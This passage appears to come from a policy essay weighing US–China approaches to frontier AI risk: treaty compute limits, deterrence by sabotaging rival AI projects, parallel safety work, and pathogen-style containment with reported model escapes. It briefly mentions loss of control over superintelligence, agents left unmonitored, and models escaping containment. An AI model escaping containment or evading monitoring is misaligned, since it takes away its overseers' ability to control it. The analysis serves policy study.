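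But a thousand H100s running for a year perform only about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is thirteen times the limit but about an eighth of the 10²⁶ at which Biden's order required companies to report. The low limit therefore leaves a safety margin, because a small violation wouldn't produce a frontier model. Better algorithms would use up that margin, in little more than a year if they became six times as efficient annually, so the draft restricts research as well. The reply is technically sound, but it doesn't give either government a reason to want the treaty, and both currently say they want to lead.

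### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that great powers deter one another from seeking dominance through AI. If one state raced for superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It doesn't require a treaty, trade or control over the other country's companies. It also addresses self-hazard, because rivals would attack the project whether they expected the state to succeed or to lose control of it. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine people staying in control of a vastly more capable superintelligence.

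Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. A saboteur has to act before the dangerous AI system exists, on uncertain evidence about how close it is to completion. The saboteur could start a war over a harmless project, or wait until sabotage is useless. The targeted state could also copy its model weights to other sites, so that destroying a data centre would only delay the project.

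Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that governments can make the threat to attack each other's AI projects more stable by saying in advance what they would attack, building data centres away from cities and allowing some inspection. These steps would help, but they require much of the verification that the plan was meant to avoid. The threat also makes an incident channel between governments more valuable, because a government whose training run was failing would urgently want to know whether the cause was a fault or a foreign attack.

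### Safety in parallel

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, favour "AI safety in parallel", in which China and the United States each make their own AI safer for their own reasons and compare methods without binding each other. This suits countries that distrust each other, because neither loses much if the other stops. The approach can also build on recent developments in China, where the government confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on a comprehensive AI law. In Hong Kong, Gong Ke called for mandatory incident reporting, which the channel with Washington would need.

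Countries working on safety in parallel won't take precautions that would make them fall behind in the race. If slowing down is worthwhile only when the other side slows down too, each will wait for the other. Supporters of parallel effort can answer that many precautions are worth taking even if the other side doesn't take them. OpenAI gained nothing by leaving its agents unmonitored in July, and the pause that followed was expensive. This reply is strong at today's level of ability, but it gets weaker as models approach the point where safety would require not building the next one.

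### Handling AI like a pathogen

People who compare AI to a pathogen start from the fact that a dangerous germ threatens even the laboratory that grows it, so governments care about containment whoever owns it. Laboratories handle most microbes under light rules and keep the deadliest behind several layers of protection. One American and one Russian laboratory hold the last declared stocks of smallpox, and the World Health Organization inspects both. Since 2007, the WHO's rules have required governments to report a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. Similar measures for AI would include isolated test computers, strict limits on who can handle the weights, quick reports of escapes, and stronger defences in the outside world.

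These rules rely on knowing which microbes are dangerous, while a developer may discover what a model can do only after training it. Developers also have a strong commercial reason to release their models, which no one has with smallpox. Treating every new frontier model as dangerous until tests justify lighter rules is a workable solution to the first problem, and would have covered the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The commercial problem is harder, because containment before release does little about a model that millions of people then use. Handling AI like a pathogen therefore makes most sense for development inside the companies, where the incidents of 2026 began.

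### The parts and their conditions

In the table, "yes" means a part of the hedge depends on the condition, and "partly" means it works better when the condition holds.

| Part of the hedge | Arms can be traded | Building is safe | Arms can be counted and checked | Government owns them | Time for both tracks | Result for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking without trust | No | No | No | Partly: companies must report incidents | No | Survives |
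| Preparing for both outcomes | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | Survives if altered: secure weights, defences, testing and verification research replace much of the race for stronger models |
| Conditional offers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Survives if altered: small steps that governments control and can withdraw |
| Strength as leverage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fails for a lead in models; access to chips keeps some value |
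| A deadline | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fails; an agreed trigger can prompt a response but not a bargain |
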